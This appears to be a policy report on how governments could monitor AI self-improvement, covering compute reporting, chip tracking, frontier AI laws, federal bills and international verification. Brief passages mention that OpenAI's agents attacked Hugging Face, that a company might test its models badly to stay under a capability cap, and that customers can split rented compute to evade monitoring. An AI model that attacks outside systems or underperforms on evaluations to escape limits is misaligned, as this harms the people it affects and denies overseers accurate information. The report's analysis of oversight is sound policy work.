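Many developers rent chips from providers, which can find out who is using them. Under "know your customer" rules like those banks have followed for years, a provider would check a large customer's identity, owners and stated purpose. It would also have a record of the customer's chip-hours. Ansari describes a proposal under which providers would total these hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

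Recent US rules have made such checks much more important for chips abroad. Since January, the United States has allowed certain chip sales to China only if the recipient screens customers to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). The November rule goes further. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop restricted companies from getting round chip export limits by renting computing power in third countries. It took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

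Under this rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That threshold equals about 750 H100s, which would need 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP. The same rule applies to companies from several other countries, including Russia and Iran. The exporter must keep records of the data centre's customer checks and treat a refusal to supply them as a warning sign. Data centres that already sold such access have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence.

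A customer can try to evade monitoring by setting up a shell company or dividing its work among providers. The November rule adds up capacity within one data centre, or across linked ones that share work, but a company might still rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators. This would work well for running thousands of small experiments, though poorly for training one large model.

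The rule may also be open to legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It had also supported a bill that would let it regulate such rentals, the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports. In November it was still pending in the Senate.

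These checks are most useful for finding unknown developers. Verifying the identity of well-known companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI adds nothing, and the November rule does not require their computing providers to report their usage. The record of chip-hours would be more informative, but a laboratory that runs its own data centre has no outside provider to keep one.

### Where the chips are

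Smuggled chips weaken both registers and customer checks. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list in 2025.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is meant to locate chips by measuring how long messages take to travel between them and Nvidia's servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from less than 100 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer a server there in under 26 milliseconds. An owner can delay the reply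 to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to identify the country in most cases but not the building.

The timing of a reply proves little unless the right chip sent it. NVIDIA offers a cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration, but only for its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The software also runs on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without that check. An owner can always unplug a machine, and an inspector would then know only that it had stopped responding.

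On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install the software. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, and Nvidia also plans in-person inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not said how it will enforce the requirement. Nvidia hasn't given a start date either.

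Congress may make some form of tracking compulsory. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March did not require companies to track chips, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By early December, lawmakers had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that this version, which is not yet law, is set to make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but that objection is harder to maintain now that Nvidia requires tracking of its own customers.

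Location data would help an overseer confirm that a company's declared chips are where it says they are. It can't show what the chips are being used for or, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out, who is using them.

### Workload records

To learn what chips are doing, an overseer needs records of the jobs that run on them. Cloud providers already keep many of these records for billing: the type and number of chips, the hours used, the power the chips draw and the traffic between them. Ansari rates this information as usable now, but each provider has it only for its own customers.

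Software can infer the type of job from such records. Classifiers trained on data from a supercomputer at MIT identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Even at that accuracy, most flagged jobs would be false alarms if AI training were a small share of all jobs. Suppose a provider handles 100,000 jobs, of which 1,000 are AI training, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would find 950 of the training jobs but also flag 4,950 others, so only about one flagged job in six would be training. Nobody has systematically tested how well the method works when users disguise their jobs, and it works less well when they divide training among several providers.

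Power meters give a rougher signal. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average, or 0.15% of the load in a 100-megawatt data centre. A frontier run would stand out far more, but a power meter alone can't distinguish it from a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

Counting operations on the chip itself would be more direct. The H100 already has counters for this, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and users can access them through the chip's control software. No working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter exists yet. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop such meters and another 4 years to install them in enough data centres. A takeoff that lasts a few years could be over by then.

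### Why self-improvement is a hard case

Compute thresholds apply to individual models, but the self-improvement loop depends on experiments and on the work of AI agents. Suppose a company has 10^27 FLOP of research compute a year and splits it as OpenAI is thought to have done in 2024, with a tenth for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If it used that tenth for a single run of 10^26 FLOP, the run would exceed the EU's threshold. The rest would be enough for 9,000 experiments of 10^23 FLOP each, all far below the threshold.

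AI systems doing research may use even less compute than the experiments they run. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs about 2×10^11 operations per token. At 100 tokens a second, 10,000 copies running continuously for a year would perform about 6×10^24 operations in writing their output. Reading long files could multiply that several times. The writing alone falls below the EU's threshold, which does not count inference in any case. According to *Beyond Training*, the revoked US order did not count inference either, and the UK's voluntary approach does not address it.

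Capabilities can also improve faster even when training compute keeps growing at the same rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so a regulator who tracked only training compute would have seen nothing unusual.

Self-improvement also makes compute thresholds go out of date faster. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take only 10^25 after about 25 months. If AI doubles the pace of that work, algorithms become nine times as efficient each year, and the same change takes about 13 months. A legislature that planned to review its threshold every two years would respond too late to this acceleration, the development it most needed to catch.

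### Reporting research compute

One remedy is to have companies report all the compute they use for research, whatever the size of each job, and how much of it AI directs. Sarma and colleagues found no frontier laboratory that systematically reports how much compute it gives to AI-directed experiments or how much of its models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

Suppose a company's research compute doubles in one year from 100 units to 200, while its largest training run stays at 20. The share used by its own AI agents rises from 5% to 30%, so their compute grows from 5 units to 60. A threshold based on the size of training runs would not detect this change. A report on how the company divides its research compute would show the twelvefold increase in compute for AI labour, but not whether that labour achieved anything.

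An outsider could check some of these figures by seeing whether the parts add up to the total.

| Figure | How an outsider could check it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Total chip-hours | Purchase records, power bills, site visits | Chips rented through another firm |
| Compute serving customers | Invoices and usage accounts | Free users leave no invoice |
| Large training runs | Long, steady use of many connected chips | Runs divided among sites |
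| Experiments | What is left after the other uses | Product development can look the same |
| AI agents doing research | Internal accounts and job logs | Agents serving customers perform the same operations |
| Share of research that AI directs | Logs of who chose, launched and approved each job | No agreed meaning of "directs" |

Checks on computing power are weakest at the level of detail needed to detect self-improvement. A coding agent that repairs a bank's software and one that repairs a training program may be copies of the same model running on the same chips. Power use and network traffic would not reliably distinguish them. An outsider would need to know who asked for the work, or read it, and only the company has those records. An evaluator embedded in the company could inspect them, but a regulator relying on chip meters or satellite images could not.

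Even with full access, someone has to define "directs". Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find the best settings for a new training method, and the agent designs and launches 200 experiments. AI directed all 200 if directing means launching the jobs, but none if it means choosing the question. Reporting both numbers would be more useful than trying to combine them.

Total research compute is easier to define and harder to fake, so it would be the better figure to require first. But it measures an input to research, so it could mislead in the same way as training compute. If AI gets better at designing experiments, a company might learn more from half as many, and its research compute could fall while its progress sped up. An overseer would have to consider the figure alongside some measure of capability.

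Fist and colleagues want companies to publish data on how far they have automated their research, but do not recommend requiring this by law. They argue that the public interest in this data outweighs its commercial sensitivity, and that leading laboratories probably already know most of the industry's general technical figures. They seem too optimistic about voluntary disclosure, given that OpenAI published the growth in its internal coding compute without the starting share. A legal duty to disclose, or a standard form that every company filled in, would make such omissions harder.

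### Privacy, secrecy and small users

Sastry and colleagues warn that careless monitoring could threaten privacy, leak commercial and strategic secrets, and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it. The risk to privacy is greatest for inference, because records of individual requests to a model could reveal what millions of people asked it, while a record of a training run concerns one company.

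An overseer monitoring self-improvement has little reason to see customers' requests. It needs only the total computing power that customers use, so it can subtract that from the company's overall use. The detailed records would cover the company's own staff and agents, who already work on systems that the company logs. Researchers might reasonably object if a regulator could use those logs to judge individuals, so a rule should limit how the regulator may use them.

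Commercial secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because competitors could learn a lot from a breakdown of compute. Companies could give exact figures to a regulator in confidence and publish ranges some months later. The delay would make the public version less useful as a warning, but the regulator would have the current figures. The regulator would, however, become a target for spies, as an outside evaluator would.

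The burden on small users depends on how much computing triggers the duty to report. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale AI computing. Suppose the duty applied only to organisations that use more than 10^26 FLOP a year for all their AI research, equivalent to about 8,000 H100s running all year. A university group with a few hundred chips would never have to file a report. A laboratory running thousands of small experiments could not avoid the duty by keeping each one small, because the threshold would apply to their total. A company could divide its research among subsidiaries, so the law would need to count them together, much as the November rule takes a customer's ultimate parent into account.

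Such a limit would also become outdated. A small company with very efficient methods might eventually automate its research with far less than 10^26 FLOP a year. Lowering the limit enough to cover that company would also cover many organisations that pose no such risk, and how far to lower it would depend on how fast efficiency improves, which current estimates put at anywhere from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

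## What the law requires and what is proposed

Without a legal requirement, companies can choose whether to report their research compute. The European Union, California and New York already have laws on frontier AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) found that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside a company or don't specify which figures the company must report.

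For AI self-improvement, what the law requires between the end of a model's training and its release matters more than what it requires at release. During that period, a company's staff can use the model to build the next one, and by release it may have done most of its work on its successor. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo 2025, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*).

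The table compares what the three laws require of the largest developers.

| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10^25 FLOP | Developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP and revenue over $500 million | Much the same as California |
| Main duties | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | Much the same, with 72 hours to report incidents |
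| Model used only inside the company | Disputed | Framework and confidential summaries, but no public report on the model | Framework and confidential summaries |
| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

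### The EU AI Act

The European fines are by far the largest. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year could owe $1.5 billion, while California's maximum fine is about $1 million. But Pistillo calls it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers internal deployment.

The case for coverage starts with the Act's rules on AI systems, which apply to anyone who puts a system into service in the EU. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The rules also apply to companies abroad if people use the system's output in the EU. An American company might therefore come under the Act if its Dublin office used code that an internal model had written in California.

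However, the duties on systemic risk apply to general-purpose models, not to systems, and only once a company places a model on the market. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if people's rights are not affected. A company could argue that its research model fits this description, but a regulator could reply that a model that helps build an AI company's products is essential to providing them.

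Article 2(8) of the Act also exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The company in the example could describe everything it does between January and July as development, though a model that writes production code every day looks more like one already in service.

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. This could create a perverse incentive, because the internal use that matters most for self-improvement may have the best chance of falling outside the law. If staff also use the January model for legal or personnel work, the company can't easily claim that research is its sole purpose. The claim is stronger if they use the model only to build its successor, although a court would still have to decide whether commercial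 model-building is "scientific" research.

The Act's Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply, and its chapter on safety and security lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the sources of systemic risk. But the Code is voluntary, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that it doesn't bind companies or courts. The European Commission has indicated that it will focus its enforcement on whether companies that signed the Code are following it. That may let it ask those companies about automated research without first winning an argument about the Act's scope.

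### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the provisions of SB 53 that explicitly cover internal use. A large developer must describe in its published framework how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must review these assessments when it decides whether to use a model extensively in-house. It must also send a summary of them to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or, as the California Legislature's analysis of *SB 53* notes, on another reasonable schedule.

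The public learns much less. A developer can wait to publish its report on a new model until just before it makes the model available to third parties, which in the example would be July, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). The summaries of internal risk are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but legislators removed that requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to another legislative analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

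Even the Office of Emergency Services might not find out that research had sped up. The summaries it receives concern catastrophic risk, and BillTrack50 gives the creation of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model as examples. METR thought Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found that the company had plausibly crossed its self-improvement threshold. A company in that position could truthfully report a low risk without mentioning how fast its research was moving.

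The revenue test leaves another gap, because a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and used its models only to build better ones would not have to send the state any summaries. Anthropic proposed a broader test in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the test would cover developers above a compute threshold that either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

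SB 53 also has no routine check that companies follow their frameworks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Newsom asked for advice after the 2024 veto, is based on the principle of "trust but verify". An earlier California Assembly analysis of *SB 53* describes a version with annual outside audits, which the final law dropped. The audits would have started in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow.

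New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions on internal use. Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic also backed, adds outside audits from 2028, the year OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress point out that neither the California law nor the New York one requires any disclosure specific to automated research. They write that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. If the laws don't cover an attack on another company, they are even less likely to cover a doubling in the pace of research.

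### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press story *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

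Amodei has said the Accord advocates steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators. The clearest example since then is METR's team inside Anthropic, which the company announced in October. But Anthropic had promised on 12 September to bring in evaluators, and OpenAI had pledged to match it, before either company signed the Accord, so it's hard to credit the Accord with this change. The Accord could have more effect on a company such as Meta, which had made no comparable promise, but only if somebody checks whether Meta has hired an auditor and what the auditor may see. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the Accord, and in October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

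### Bills in Congress

Fist and colleagues describe several federal bills that would cover internal models. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would apply much of California's approach nationally. Developers would have to explain in their public frameworks how they review risk assessments before using a model internally. They would also have to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report critical incidents within 72 hours, noting whether internal use was involved. The bill also has much broader regulatory provisions. The reports it requires, like California's, cover risk but not the pace of research.

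The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, comes closer to covering self-improvement. It would require a report on an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" advanced AI research. But researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models what to work on, so on a literal reading of "unprompted", a model could do most of a company's research at its staff's request without triggering a report. Dropping that word would fix the problem, but the bill would then need to define "materially", because today's models already speed up some research.

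A third bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act of May 2025, would better protect employees who report security vulnerabilities, violations of the law or dangers to the public. This could matter a lot for internal deployment, because staff may be the only people who know that a model's summary of risk is misleading.

#### Anthropic's draft and state law

Anthropic shared its own draft bill with Congress, and the text leaked. In his article on the company's conduct, Mowshowitz describes the bill as a reworked FRONTIER Act, tougher in places and softer in others. He was not sure it was better than no new law, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin objected that it seemed to stop states from blocking dangerous deployments while setting an "enormously high bar" for the federal government to block them. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

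Anthropic has taken more than one position this year on whether federal law should override state law. In June, the company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a "surgical" override, under which states could still regulate matters such as child safety but not the safety functions that a federal law covered. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that states should be free to go further on frontier safety, but he would accept a federal override on more ordinary questions, such as deepfakes and content labels. His position is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's in June.

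If Congress passed a law that required only disclosure and overrode state laws on frontier safety, it could end Illinois's audits without replacing them, leaving less oversight than before. A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid this problem, but rules would still differ between states, and a company can reasonably want one set of rules instead of fifty.

None of this is likely to be settled in 2026. According to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced. The new majority may be keener to regulate, but Trump can veto what it passes.

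### Proposals for automated research

The paper by Chan, Winter and their colleagues has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The company authors signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so their signatures don't commit their employers.

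They want governments to prepare before research accelerates. They calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months if AI took over all AI research, returns to research stayed at the levels that past data suggest, and no other bottleneck appeared. AI would then advance as much in about five weeks as it does in a year now. A legislature that started work on a bill when the acceleration became obvious would probably finish too late.

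Sarma and colleagues at RAND found no disclosed AI system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Because the speed of progress is uncertain, they look for policies that would work well across a range of possible trajectories. Fist and colleagues similarly favour measures that are useful even if automated research never becomes dangerous. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

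The table compares the three proposals that go into most detail on what governments should do.

| | Chan, Winter and colleagues | Fist and colleagues | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Consider requiring standard figures on automation, the pace of progress and research spending | Require disclosure of risk management, but leave research figures voluntary | Require risk assessments when training or internal use begins |
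| Outside evaluators | Consider requiring tests before internal use, or auditors inside companies | Place government staff inside companies and organise a network of evaluators | Require testing, audits and embedded evaluators |
| Incidents | Report those involving internal AI | Require reports by law | Require reports of serious incidents |
| Government expertise | Fund outside measurement and plan for emergencies | At least $84 million a year for the federal AI centre | An agency able to set capability thresholds |
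| Limits on research | Consider limits on capability growth and prepare ways to pause specific work | Guidelines, and incentives to redirect resources | Power to block training and internal use, and a waiting period |

All three proposals would give outsiders more information about what happens inside companies, and none would rely on companies alone to judge it. Fist and colleagues want to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. They would expand it to 184 staff and give it a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet. They regard $84 million as the minimum funding, which is not much more than METR raised in commitments in six months.

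#### Whether to require figures on research

Fist and colleagues list many figures that companies should publish, including the compute spent on AI-designed experiments, how often people intervene, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. But they would legally require companies to publish only information about managing risk. Chan, Winter and colleagues would consider requiring companies to report figures to governments and auditors. The two positions differ less than they seem to, since a confidential report to a regulator threatens trade secrets much less than publication does.

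Some of the figures are useful only if a regulator has them from every company. To estimate the returns to research, for example, economists need to know how companies divide their spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for AI agents. A company has little reason to volunteer this if its rivals don't, which is an argument for requiring companies to report it, at least in confidence.

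Even complete figures might not settle whether an intelligence explosion is coming. Although CSET's *When AI Builds AI* considers better access to indicators valuable, it warns that people with different expectations make different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data on automation may not resolve their disagreement. Legislators should therefore not delay every other measure until the data prove that an intelligence explosion is coming.

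#### Whether to limit research

In June, Amodei wanted regulators to be able to block or reverse a model's release, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he extended the power to training and internal use, which matters for self-improvement. Under this proposal, the company in the example would have to assess the new model's alignment, monitoring and security when training began and again when staff began using it in January, and a regulator could step in at either point. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the regulator would have to follow clearly defined procedures.

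This blocking power lets a company go ahead unless the agency objects, so a slow or understaffed agency misses research it should have stopped. It differs from a licensing system, in which the company can't begin until an official approves and delays at the agency hold up research. Amodei would license outside testers but would not require each company to hold a licence for its research. Chan, Winter and colleagues' idea of testing a model before internal use could fit either system, depending on whether the evaluator may refuse permission.

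One proposal, which has no counterpart in Amodei's plan, is to limit how far AI capabilities may rise in a given period. Unlike a waiting period, such a limit would control the size of each improvement. It would need a measure of capability that companies can't easily manipulate. If an index could rise by only 20 points a year, for example, a company close to the limit would have a reason to test its models badly so that they score lower.

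Chan, Winter and colleagues also want some automated research to run on networks with no outside connection, and want governments and data-centre operators to prepare ways to pause particular jobs. These measures address events like the Hugging Face attack more directly than a limit on overall progress would, and less would be lost by adopting them if the fears about acceleration proved wrong.

Fist and colleagues want CAISI to write guidelines with thresholds for unacceptable risk, required levels of human oversight, and a plan for moving staff and compute if a company passes a threshold. Neither the government nor companies would have to commit to following the guidelines. Fist and colleagues see the main value in having rehearsed the decisions. This is useful, but guidelines alone would not restrain a company that thought its rivals were ignoring them.

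Fist and colleagues want to avoid a regulatory system that could concentrate power in a few companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a government could use poorly designed powers to slow every company except one it favours. Court review would reduce the risk of such abuse, but a case could easily take longer than developing a new model.

### Whether legislators can write good standards

In February, Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that Americans mostly relied on faith in the laboratories, with no law setting safety standards for frontier models or requiring tests of AI systems engineered by other AI systems. He nevertheless opposed such standards for the time being. He doubted that officials could design standards better than companies' existing practices, and thought that official standards would probably make safety and security worse.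 He also argued that advanced AI would change what standards could achieve and what people wanted from them.

Ball's doubt counts most against a power to block models. An agency has to know how safe a model must be before it can reject one as unsafe. Amodei wants an agency to set thresholds, with safety requirements that rise with a model's capability. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that his essay doesn't propose values for those thresholds. A waiting period requires less technical knowledge because nobody has to judge whether the model is safe.

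A legislature needs to know even less to require disclosure. It can require a company to report how it divides its compute without knowing the right division. SB 53 lets companies choose their own safeguards and requires them to disclose them, which Ball considers partly a strength. Disclosure does need common definitions, however, because Anthropic and OpenAI measure automation in ways that aren't comparable. Chan, Winter and colleagues ask for standardised reporting.

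Companies can also satisfy a disclosure rule without revealing much. Mowshowitz thinks any company could game a required risk report if it wanted to. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy. He expects a company to submit one document for the law and keep another "for real" if it has to. An outsider who sees only the legal document can't tell how closely it matches what the company does.

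Ball thinks the greater weakness of SB 53 and the RAISE Act is that neither provides a way to verify compliance. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first release since SB 53 took effect, people were arguing online about whether the company had followed its own safety policy. Ball would prefer that private auditors check compliance under public oversight, as they do with company accounts. By his rough estimate, public companies pay their auditors less than 0.1% of revenue on average. At that rate, an AI company with $50 billion in revenue would pay under $50 million a year, which it could easily afford.

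Financial auditors check every company's accounts against the same principles. An AI auditor working under SB 53 could check a company only against its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework would pass easily. Ball notes that a private body writes the accounting principles and a federal regulator oversees that body. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create by early 2027 could write shared standards for AI audits, but the companies would be writing the rules for their own audits unless a regulator had the power to reject those rules.

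## International agreements and how compliance could be checked

A country can require audits of its own laboratories but not of a rival's. If the United States made its developers wait before using each new model for research, it would want to know that Chinese developers were waiting too, and China would want the same assurance about American developers.

### Why each side is tempted to cheat

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares agreements without verification to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but if both cheat, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

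Suppose the United States and China have promised each other to slow down. The table gives made-up scores for each outcome, with the American score first.

| What the countries do | No verification | 60% chance of catching a cheat in time |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| The US slows, China races | 0, 4 | 0.6, 2.2 |
| The US races, China slows | 4, 0 | 2.2, 0.6 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

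Without verification, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if China slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. The same is true for China, so both countries race and each scores 1.

In the last column, the honest country has a 60% chance of catching the cheat early enough to start racing too, in which case both score 1. A cheat now scores 2.2 on average, less than the 3 it gets by keeping the agreement. But racing is still the better reply to a country that races openly, so verification makes an agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one.

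With these scores, a chance of detection above one third is enough to deter cheating. False alarms raise that threshold. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest country 20% of the time and the agreement then collapsed, honesty would be worth only 2.6, and the chance of detecting real cheating would have to exceed 47%.

The gain from cheating matters even more. If a secret lead were worth 10 instead of 4, deterring cheating would require a 78% chance of detection. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* raises the possibility that the leading country would have no incentive to accept monitoring if a large enough lead in AI brought a lasting and decisive advantage.

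The table also wrongly treats the countries as equals. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Such a threat would lower China's score for racing but would not make second place more attractive.

### Layers of verification

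*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors would need to confirm both that a country uses its chips as declared and that it has no undeclared uses, either in known data centres or on hidden chips. It describes six layers of verification that could eventually each provide separate evidence of compliance: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence.

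#### Counting and inspecting chips

An inspector needs to know which chips exist before checking what they do. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed an early system in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records that let an inspector confirm which training run the snapshot came from. Governments would monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could stockpile untracked chips.

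Random sampling makes it practical to check how a country uses its declared chips. If a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run, an inspector who examines 300 at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 10,000. But if those 10,000 chips were never declared, the inspector won't find them by examining more of the declared ones. Smuggled chips and chips sold before tracking began are therefore a bigger problem than a shortage of inspectors.

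Satellite images and public records can reveal large building projects, but Baker and colleagues treat them as less robust supplements to the six layers. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered sites without losing much efficiency. If so, inspectors would have to cover small data centres too.

#### Checking what the chips do

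The most detailed evidence would come from the chips. Some already have features that restrict which software can start up or protect data during processing. An agreement could use similar features to make a chip log its work for confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But a country may not trust a chip that its rival designed, and chips without secure features might need replacing.

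Devices placed beside the chips avoid some of this difficulty, because both countries could examine them before installation and fit them to existing machines. A network tap would record the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job. Sensors would measure a signal such as power use, from which an inspector could estimate total computing. The inspector would then re-run parts of the declared jobs on a trusted cluster to check whether they gave the declared results, and whether the jobs together accounted for the estimated total.

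All of these methods require secret material. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both countries have verified, where software would analyse confidential records without exposing them. For example, the software could check an American developer's records, and China would learn only that the run had stayed under the limit. In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack again argues that new tools could make rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets.

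Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computations as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They also call the goal achievable "within a few years", so the five-year estimate may include some margin. Either way, a slow takeoff could be far advanced before the equipment is ready.

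#### Asking people, and spying

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them the verification methods closest to being ready. A treaty could give employees a confidential way to report violations and let inspectors question staff separately to look for inconsistencies. How well this works depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A government determined to cheat could threaten anyone who talked, so whistleblowers would need protection from their own state.

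Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the monitored country's cooperation. But their evidence is harder to use in a dispute, because other countries may be unable to check it and the agencies may not want to reveal their sources.

Combining layers helps if they have different weaknesses. Suppose each of three layers has a 30% chance of catching a violation. If those chances are independent, at least one layer will catch it 66% of the time, well above the one-third mark in the payoff example. If any trick that defeats one layer also defeats the other two, the chance stays at 30%.

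Adding layers also creates more ways to misuse the system. Inspectors could steal models, and a device that can shut chips down gives its operator leverage over another country's economy. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### What self-improvement leaves for an inspector to find

Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers for activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Large training runs fit that description, but much of the self-improvement loop is smaller and harder to recognise.

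| Rule | Physical trace | What an inspector would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on the size of training runs | Thousands of chips working together for months | Whether there are other chips elsewhere |
| A cap on total research compute | Chips and power use | Which jobs are research |
| A waiting period | The end of a large training run | What people use the new model for afterwards |
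| A ban on AI directing research | Nothing beyond the ordinary running of a model | Who made the decisions |
| A ban on an algorithmic idea | Small experiments that resemble many others | What the researchers were trying to do |

An AI system that does AI research runs inference, which verification research has studied less than training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), a survey of the field, covers how to detect unauthorised development but leaves unauthorised deployment and inference to later work.

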